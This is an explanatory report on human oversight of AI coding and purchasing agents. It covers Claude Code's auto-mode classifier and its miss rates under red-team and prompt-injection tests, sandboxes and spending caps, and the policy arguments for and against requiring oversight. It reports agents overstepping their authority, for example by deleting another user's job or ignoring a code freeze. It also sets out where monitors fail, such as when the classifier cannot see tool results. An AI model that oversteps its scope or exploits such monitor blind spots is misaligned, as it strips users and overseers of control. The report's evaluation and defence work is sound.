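More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more software. IT Brew describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers, in which agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%. Releases rose by only 20%, which the researchers attributed to human bottlenecks. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 firms that found a large rise in code but no increase in shipped software. *Les agents IA de codage produisent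 plus de code* reports that review times rose by 49% and review requests nearly doubled, which cancelled out the time saved in writing the code.

### Managing agents becomes part of the job

Anthropic's staff use agents unusually heavily, so the company is an early example of what supervising them involves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

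Employees increasingly use Claude to manage other agents. This "meta-work" includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, that it rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. This is a share of sessions with Claude, not of the working day, but it suggests that some of the effort people save on approving actions goes into a different kind of oversight, watching many agents at once.

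In these sessions, an agent was waiting for a person about 80% of the time. This waiting isn't necessarily wasteful. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is a small loss compared with an employee dropping something important to answer it.

The report also has some evidence on code quality. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the report compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters wrote much more code, and their colleagues later deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers did not adopt agents at random. The comparison also misses mistakes that nobody noticed.

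### When a rule fixes the ratio

Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to each human hour came about because employees kept starting more agents, not because anyone set it. By contrast, when the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016, they barred a person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver. To get a waiver, an operator had to satisfy the agency that its flights would be safe.

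If each pilot may supervise only one drone, a delivery company that wants 100 drones in the air needs 100 pilots. If a waiver let each pilot supervise 20, it would need five. The cost of supervision therefore limits how many drones the company can fly. The company has to justify the change to the regulator before it reduces the number of pilots, while a Claude Code user could make a similar reduction in supervision with one click.

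A fixed ratio guarantees that the company employs enough pilots but can't make them pay attention. It would be harder to apply to software agents, because one agent can start several others in seconds, and the rule would have to specify whether each one counts. Ten agents that only search the web may need less supervision than one that can make payments.

### Delay or removal

Whether the burden of oversight slows deployment or leads people to remove the oversight seems to depend largely on who controls the check. Individual programmers could turn off Claude Code's permission prompts themselves, and many did. Nuro's engineers wanted to do the same, but their employer wouldn't allow it, so they had to keep the prompts until an alternative existed. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 limited their agents to a few steps at a time and accepted less capable systems as a result.

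Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when it released new models. This suggests that habits and products, as well as ability, were limiting the agents' autonomy. It doesn't show that people were wrong to be cautious, and Anthropic, which sells agents, has an interest in concluding that they were.

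Some developers have reduced the burden by requiring approval for only some actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs her confirmation to write elsewhere in her home directory, where it could alter its own permissions, and every time it submits a job. The design includes an "autopilot" level with no confirmations, but the developers have not moved any type of action to it.

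Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article make similar exceptions. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and Zhou reads whatever the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. But these customers are experienced users who worked out for themselves where they wanted a check. A new user who accepts the default may never consider the question.

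## Automated review and limits set in advance

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, makes most of the approval decisions the programmer would otherwise make. The other main substitute for approving each action is for someone to set limits in advance on what the agent may touch, send or spend. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so no judgement is needed while the agent runs. Claude Code uses both methods, and they fail in different ways.

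### How auto mode decides

In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, though it may belong to someone else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this among the actions the classifier should block.

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or her employer has written to allow particular actions, refuse them or require a prompt. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

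The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want them to sway its decisions the wrong way. It also doesn't see what the tools returned, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Because the classifier doesn't see the results, it can't tell whether the agent found a job number or made it up when the user never gave one.

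The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from sending sensitive data outside the company, deploying software to production, deleting cloud storage data in bulk, or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also stops the agent from merging code that no human has approved, which preserves human review at a later stage. A user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action, but a vague request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

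When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again until she approves the action. She therefore returns when the agent is stuck, which may not be when the danger is greatest, and she gets no prompt for a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to prompt. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action isn't carried out, but Claude keeps working.

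### Anthropic's evidence and two outside tests

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. It also allowed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

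In the flagged work sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates can't show which mode is safer overall, because users chose their own mode and only flagged sessions were counted. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If manual sessions were flagged more often instead, auto mode would look even better than it does in the published figures. Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode's sessions were flagged, and it included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

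The model that graded the sessions used two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, from a reversible change to a scratch file up to irreversible harm across a company, and "serious" meant 7 or more. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In the earlier test, the classifier's most common mistake was misjudging what the user had asked for. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count some of the harm that got past the classifier as requested by the user, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The gap between the modes held at every severity level tested, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but the grader could still be making this mistake.

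Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are more convincing, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the others. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary work.

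Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode.

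### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The tasks involved cleaning up code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers counted as authorised by the user.

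Part of the explanation is that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload, and don't consider the two results contradictory.

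In each of Anthropic's 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had recognised it as a problem. The commands in the tester experiment were plainly dangerous. In the 128 scenarios, however, a forbidden action could look just like a permitted one. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets and mean only her own files, without saying so.

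In a November 2026 follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same scenarios on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three automated reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so an automated reviewer could only have guessed those rules.

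Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, such as only files owned by one person, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The first and third columns of figures come from a repeat of the original test, so they differ slightly from the rates above.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
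|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas an office manager's statements would have gaps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which also tested vague instructions, found that agents overstepped consistently across products and models,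 and describes such instructions as common in this kind of work.

These results offer some support for asking the user, because she knows which files are hers and the classifier lacks that information. But neither study tested people, so it is unclear whether she would notice the wrong owner in a permission prompt.

### What a second, human check adds

In the tester experiment, people blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so adding human review raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

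At $2 a review, having a person check the commands that the classifier has allowed is worth the money only if the expected loss from each command exceeds about $39. Few routine commands carry that much risk after screening, though a payment or a change to a live database might. The 5% catch rate used here is based on only six cases, and the true rate could easily be half or double that, which would put the break-even point at about $77 or $19.

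Trained reviewers who see only escalated cases might do much better. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's first tests. Out of 10,000 actions, it blocks about 48, of which about 8 are dangerous. A reviewer of those cases has a reason to stay alert, because about one in six is a real danger. She also has time to investigate, and her own work isn't held up until she approves the action.

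However, she sees only the actions that the classifier has stopped. She can release the 40 harmless ones, which is useful, but she can't catch the two dangerous ones that got through. Showing her everything that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared wouldn't help much. On the same assumptions, she would read about 810 actions to find a dangerous one, which is nearly as tedious as reading every action.

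It makes more sense to escalate actions to a person based on their consequences. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that always force a prompt for chosen actions, whatever the classifier would have decided. A company could require a prompt for every payment to a new supplier and train someone to check the account details. It still wouldn't know how many errors that person catches until it tested them with planted ones.

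### Limits that software enforces

Such a rule works because the software only has to recognise the action, not judge it. The simplest limits remove the means to do harm. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete its rows, even if it badly misunderstands a request.

Written instructions are weaker than enforced limits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a rules file and, in some runs, a gate that blocked destructive operations. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case it blocked an agent seven times, and the agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, agents took actions the rules would have prohibited in 4 of 60 runs. That rate is low, but one violation can be enough to cause harm, as when Replit's agent ignored a code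 freeze.

Claude Code offers limits of different strengths. If a user types "don't push until I review", the classifier will enforce that, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A deny rule is stronger because it blocks the action before the classifier sees it, and no later request can override it. A third kind of limit, between these two in strength, covers actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A model still decides which actions belong in this category, so the limit can fail if the model misjudges an action.

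A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. An agent can work there without approval because its mistakes stay inside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Codex, a separate agent takes the user's place in deciding whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page cautions that the reviewer evaluates only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross, and that broad permissions can remove the boundary.

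Sandboxes also take work. Somebody has to configure each new capability and check that the sandbox is isolated. An agent that must update a customer database can't be fully isolated, and giving it access exposes the data the company most wants to protect. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to run without internet access, but they had it, and nobody noticed for months.

A spending cap limits the loss, L, in the break-even formula without changing the chance of a mistake. A cap of £6,000 per order still lets ten bad orders cost £60,000, whereas a cap of £6,000 per month limits their total cost that month to £6,000, even if the office manager didn't foresee what would go wrong. But she has to set the cap high enough to buy the chairs, so it won't protect her if the chairs are bad.

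### Does oversight before the run count?

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in their September 2026 account that the manager who sets the spending cap can be overseeing the agent even if she is asleep when it spends the money. They call this *anticipatory oversight*. It starts with the written instructions described earlier, which include when the agent must hand a decision back. After a run, the person compares the agent's record with her instructions and revises them before the next run. In their example of the secretary agent that turns away students, the academic looks at a week of refusals and discovers that she had never written that supervising students comes first.

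An obvious objection is that setting limits in advance is not oversight. An engineer who fits a kettle with an automatic cut-out sets such a limit, but she does not oversee the kettle's use. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of oversight requires a person who actively monitors the system and can intervene. A manager who sets limits for an agent and then goes to sleep is not monitoring the agent and cannot intervene.

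Baum and colleagues help answer this, because they set conditions that the kettle engineer doesn't meet. They require the agent's behaviour to depend on what the person wrote. The manager has real control if removing a supplier from the approved list makes the next payment to it fail, but not if adding "prefer suppliers who treat their workers well" makes no difference to the orders. She must also be able to check the agent's record against her instructions, and her revisions must take effect in time for the next run. A million machine-readable explanations wouldn't meet these conditions, because nobody could get through them.

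The conditions under which an agent hands a decision back to a person matter most for the objection, because they bring a person in during the run. They work only if somebody is there to answer. An unattended Claude Code run that carries on after twenty blocks has limits, but no human is overseeing it at that moment.

Setting limits before an agent runs can count as human oversight, in the form of strategic oversight, if the people who set the limits also inspect the results, revise the limits and can be reached when the agent needs human input. A company that installs an agent and never reads its default rules isn't overseeing it in this sense, even if the defaults are excellent. Whether the law accepts such arrangements is a separate question.

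Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention. They concede that documents and inspection schedules can become empty formalities, and that their framework makes this easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Under their framework, the person in charge owes an explanation to people harmed within her area of responsibility even if she did everything right, though she doesn't necessarily deserve blame. If a high-risk agent can't meet their conditions, they think the company should postpone using it. They consider the record of current agents "sobering", so this condition could delay anyone hoping to replace prompts with a policy document.

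### Who writes the rules, and who checks the reviewer

Anthropic supplies auto mode's default rules, an employer can add rules for all its developers, and each developer can add her own. Anthropic warns that the combined rules aren't a firm boundary, because a developer's exception can override some of her employer's blocks. To create a block that developers can't override, an employer has to use a deny rule in centrally managed settings.

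Claude Code can also draft the description of what the classifier should trust, using the project's files and commands from recent sessions. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, but she can edit individual entries afterwards. She may give this decision no more thought than she gave permission prompts, although it may matter more than a hundred of them.

Anthropic also changes the defaults. Earlier releases blocked agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, and later ones allow it unless another rule applies. An employer that never changed the settings would have lost that check by installing updates. Anthropic probably knows more than the employer about how agents fail, but it doesn't know which of the employer's projects go live as soon as someone changes the main branch.

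Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker can share an agent's blind spots if both use the same model, context and evidence. Only 4 of the 63 documents they examined clearly showed a checker that was separate from the agent. They want documentation to state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how that differs from the agent's evidence, and what happens when the check fails.

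Auto mode does fairly well on these points, since its classifier works from different material than the agent and can stop an action. However, the classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so if a programmer also chooses Sonnet 5 for her agent, the model is reviewing its own work with less information. Two different Claude models will probably still share some mistakes, because the errors of models from one developer overlap, as described earlier.

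Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it chose which tests to commission and report. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and it published the unflattering 17% itself, but the least favourable results came from researchers it hadn't hired. An employer could use another company's reviewer, but would need to test that reviewer too. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same checking job with the original requests, miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated good actions from bad still blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

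## Arguments for and against requiring human oversight

An agent's maker, the employer and the user now mostly decide among themselves whether a person checks the agent's actions. A requirement would take away part of that choice. There are four main arguments for a requirement and five against. Both sides use "human oversight" for arrangements as different as clicking on a prompt and deciding whether to use an agent at all, so an argument that works against one arrangement can fail against another.

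### Risk and full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents and that people should keep some control over all other agents. They reason that the more decisions people hand over to an agent, the more ways it has to cause harm and the fewer chances people have to prevent it. They also argue that a fully autonomous agent could override the limits people had set, and that no clear benefit makes up for this.

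Mitchell and colleagues considered how 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, are affected as an agent moves up a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details about people who never agreed to its use. Some benefits also grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can take on more work. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

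They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

A growing risk may still be worth taking, though, and Mitchell and colleagues reasoned from publications and product descriptions without measuring how often agents at each level cause harm. Their argument is also limited by their definition of a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, although their scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. The definition excludes a coding agent that stays within a well-built sandbox, and also a purchasing agent that never writes code but could spend a company's whole budget overnight. The argument is strong against agents that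 nobody can restrain, but it doesn't establish how closely people should supervise ordinary ones.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at level 1 pursues objectives that people set, one at level 2 can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. The researchers define a fully autonomous AI as a level 3 system without responsible human oversight. They worry most that such a system could replace its assigned goal with one that threatens humanity's existence. They decline to set a time limit on their position because some of their arguments would hold however much AI improved.

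Since this definition already includes a lack of oversight, anyone who thinks AI needs oversight will accept the conclusion almost automatically. The conclusion also doesn't apply to most current agents. The office manager's agent, for example, is at level 1 or 2 because it buys the chairs she asked for. But Adewumi and colleagues consider autonomous weapons at level 2 an existential threat if nobody responsible oversees them, so the harm a system could do must matter as well as its level.

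### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the manager's agent cancels an order with a small workshop that has already bought the timber. The manager did not know about it, the developers could not have predicted it, and blaming the agent would not help the workshop. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody had the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires. If someone should be responsible for serious harm, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or control, then people who use agents must keep enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

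Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out how much is enough. They were responding to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many scholars and policymakers had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They proposed two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
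- *Tracing*: people can always trace what the system did back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

The purchasing agent would fail the tracking condition if the manager's moral objection to a supplier made no difference to what the agent bought. It would meet the tracing condition only if at least one person at the manager's company or at the developer understood what the agent can do and recognised her own responsibility for it.

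An agent could meet both conditions without anyone approving its payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control, and that merely being in the loop doesn't give a person control. That person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the theory as basing control mainly on how well a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on their direct influence over it.

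Some participants in the weapons debate insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while one scholar thought that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks could preserve control. This disagreement resembles the one over whether people should approve an agent's individual actions or its plan.

The two conditions would be hard to write into a rule. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons don't always favour a single action. If one supplier is cheaper and another treats its workers better, the manager's reasons may not settle which to choose. The agent can then consider them all and still make a choice that none of them explains. Kozlovski also describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. *Meaningful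 Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, found that researchers who use the phrase "meaningful human control" don't agree on which conditions are essential.

Responsibility also doesn't always require this much control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A court could therefore order the company to compensate the workshop even if nobody had overseen the agent.

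The moral duty to explain that Baum and colleagues place on the person in charge also applies when she did nothing wrong, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify the cancellation nor offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known. The developer may also owe an explanation, but that doesn't reduce the duty of the person in charge. This supports putting a person in charge of the agent's limits, but it is only a weak reason to make her approve every action.

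### A person who can hear reasons

No set of rules anticipates every case, so a fair decision sometimes requires someone to listen to the circumstances and make an exception. For example, a workshop owner might want to explain that a flood delayed his delivery and ask for another week. If software can only apply its rules, the people it affects should be able to reach a human who can make an exception.

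In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green adds that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to challenge it. He also cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than humans' and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

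Even so, Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, a position he attributes to Huq. A right to speak to a person is worth little if that person can't change anything. The premise about rules is also weaker for agents built on language models, because they can read the owner's explanation and extend the deadline. But an agent that considers the owner's reasons still doesn't owe him an answer the way a person does. In Baum and colleagues' example of the secretary agent, a student who has lost her supervision meetings is entitled to an answer from the academic, even if the academic can't work out why the agent declined the meetings.

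Under this argument, a hearing after the decision would often be enough. A person has to be involved before the decision only when an appeal would come too late, for instance because the owner would already have laid off staff. The argument is no reason to require human approval of a routine order from a large furniture company.

### Costs that outsiders bear

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate choice by its developers. If developers and the companies that use agents make that choice, but outsiders bear some of the losses when something goes wrong (what economists call an externality), then companies that count only their own losses will choose too little oversight. The law should therefore require more oversight than companies adopt voluntarily.

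The argument applies standard economics to agents, and other writers supply its premises separately. Mitchell and colleagues describe the privacy risk to people who never agreed to an agent's use, and Baum and colleagues mention communities that did not consent to a deployment. In the earlier furniture order example, the $2 check was worth its cost only if the company counted the workshop's losses.

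Liability might solve this problem without a rule about oversight. If the company had to compensate the workshop in full, it would count the workshop's loss as its own. It might then pay for the check or find a cheaper and more reliable precaution, such as software that never lets the agent cancel a confirmed order. A law requiring a human check would push it towards the more expensive option.

Liability works badly when the victims don't know that an agent harmed them, when the company can't afford to pay, or when money can't repair the damage, as with leaked medical records. In those cases, the argument for requiring precautions in advance is strong. Whether human oversight should be the precaution depends on whether a person would prevent the harm.

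### Friction without safety

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it was too early to mandate particular ways for people to interact with agents. It had concluded from its study of Claude Code that experienced users oversee agents by monitoring and intervening. If so, a law that makes them approve every action will slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would prefer policymakers to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

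The premise describes what experienced users do, which may not be what is safest. Most of the evidence also comes from software engineering, where, as Anthropic points out, people can test and compare software before they release it. Anthropic adds that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Its later experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, is better evidence against blanket approval rules than the study it relied on in February.

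Anthropic's objection also applies only to rules that prescribe a form of interaction, and its preferred test could itself become a requirement. A company would fail that test if its agent worked too fast for anyone to stop it or kept no record that a person could follow. However, the test would need a way to establish that people do monitor the agent, since a user who could intervene may never look at the screen.

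### Rules that make a flawed system acceptable

Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm even if everyone complies. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, most of them proposed or enacted laws. These policies assume that a person can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green concludes that oversight rules reassure the public without removing the danger, and allow agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or reject.

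One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The judge's discretion made the tool seem acceptable, but the court had not established that the tool was good enough to use.

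A company could respond to doubts about its purchasing agent by saying that a manager approves each payment. But the agent might still choose suppliers badly, and the manager might see only an account number.

However, Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms instead of relying on "human oversight", a term he uses only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the proposal. Green would prohibit some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system was.

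So his critique of approval rules is also an argument for a stricter requirement. That requirement would need changes to suit companies, since a public consultation would be excessive for a routine purchase such as office chairs. But a company could still have to show that its human checks work before relying on them to justify using an agent.

### The person who takes the blame

One objection to requiring human oversight is that it can make a person formally responsible for a system without giving her the means to control it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation. If the overseer lacks the information,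 time or authority to prevent a failure, an oversight rule will direct blame at her and away from the people who designed the system and decided to use it.

In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also left a recurring fault with clogged filters unresolved. News reports concentrated on the operators' error.

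Elish finds a related problem in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

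Human operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer, partly because investigators had traced the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known. Elish also writes about public blame, not legal liability.

Even without a law, a company can shift blame to its users by telling them to check everything the agent does. A well-written requirement could make that harder. Kozlovski notes that naming the safety driver as responsible isn't enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the driver also needs suitable training and a system that lets her act on that responsibility. Elish's cases are a good reason to give overseers such training and systems, and to keep developers and employers responsible as well.

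### When a person makes things worse

A human check can harm people by delaying a good action or replacing it with a bad one. If an agent is good enough, these harms will exceed the harms the check prevents, and a law requiring the check will leave people worse off.

Suppose an agent makes 95 of 100 decisions correctly. A reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules six of its good decisions, so only 92 of the final decisions are right. Green cites several experiments in which people overrode algorithms in ways that did more harm than good. Oversight can also cause delay, which matters most in an emergency. An agent that could disconnect an infected computer at 3 a.m. is no help if it has to wait for someone to wake up.

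Human intervention made things worse at Three Mile Island, where a local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on. In the missile alarm of 1980, people prevented a disaster. One difference is that the people checking the alarm could compare separate warning systems, while the plant's operators relied on a misleading reading. A reviewer who sees only what an AI agent shows her is closer to the operators' position.

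These harms count against some requirements more than others. If the manager wrongly blocks an order, she can usually place it the next day, but she may never recover a payment to a fraudster. More wrongly blocked actions are therefore acceptable when a wrongly approved one can't be undone. When delay is dangerous and the action is easy to undo, as with the infected computer, the agent can act at once and a person can review the decision afterwards.

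### Whether alignment will make oversight unnecessary

Oversight is useful because agents sometimes do what people don't want. One argument against requiring it permanently is that, as developers get better at aligning agents with human intentions, there will be fewer such actions to catch, and the burden of oversight will eventually outweigh its benefits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises this objection in order to answer it.

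The paper first replies that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment this good. It adds that training on users' preferences is unlikely to achieve it, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less careful. It also argues that an agent can never be perfect for everyone, because its users have different and sometimes conflicting needs.

That last reply applies even more to people who don't use the agent. An agent perfectly aligned with the manager would cancel the workshop's order if she cared only about the price. Better alignment would also meet only the tracking condition of meaningful human control, so somebody would still have to understand the agent and be responsible for it.

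The objection holds for many routine actions. If an agent almost never makes a certain kind of mistake and the mistake does little damage, a person shouldn't have to check for it. But the company needs evidence that the mistake is rare, and somebody has to gather that evidence and notice if it changes. That is a reason to review any list of mandatory approvals regularly and to shorten it when the evidence allows.

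### What the evidence on each side can support

Critics of oversight have good evidence that people are poor at approving actions one at a time. It doesn't follow that people are poor at deciding whether to use an agent, setting its spending limits or noticing after a month that it favours one supplier. These tasks don't require quick answers to dozens of prompts a day, and people can take time to consult colleagues or records. But nobody has shown that people do these tasks well.

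Supporters of a requirement can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a person who is accountable for an agent's work will also catch its errors. Accountability is a reason to name someone, but naming her doesn't make her any better at spotting a wrong account number. A company director may have to answer for an accident at a factory she has never visited, but that doesn't mean she could have prevented it by watching. A rule meant to secure accountability should specify who owes an explanation and to whom. If the aim is to catch errors, the rule should require the company to show that its reviewers catch them.

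### When a person is essential

Human oversight is essential when only it would prevent unacceptable harm. Four considerations are relevant to whether that is the case, and they support different kinds of oversight.

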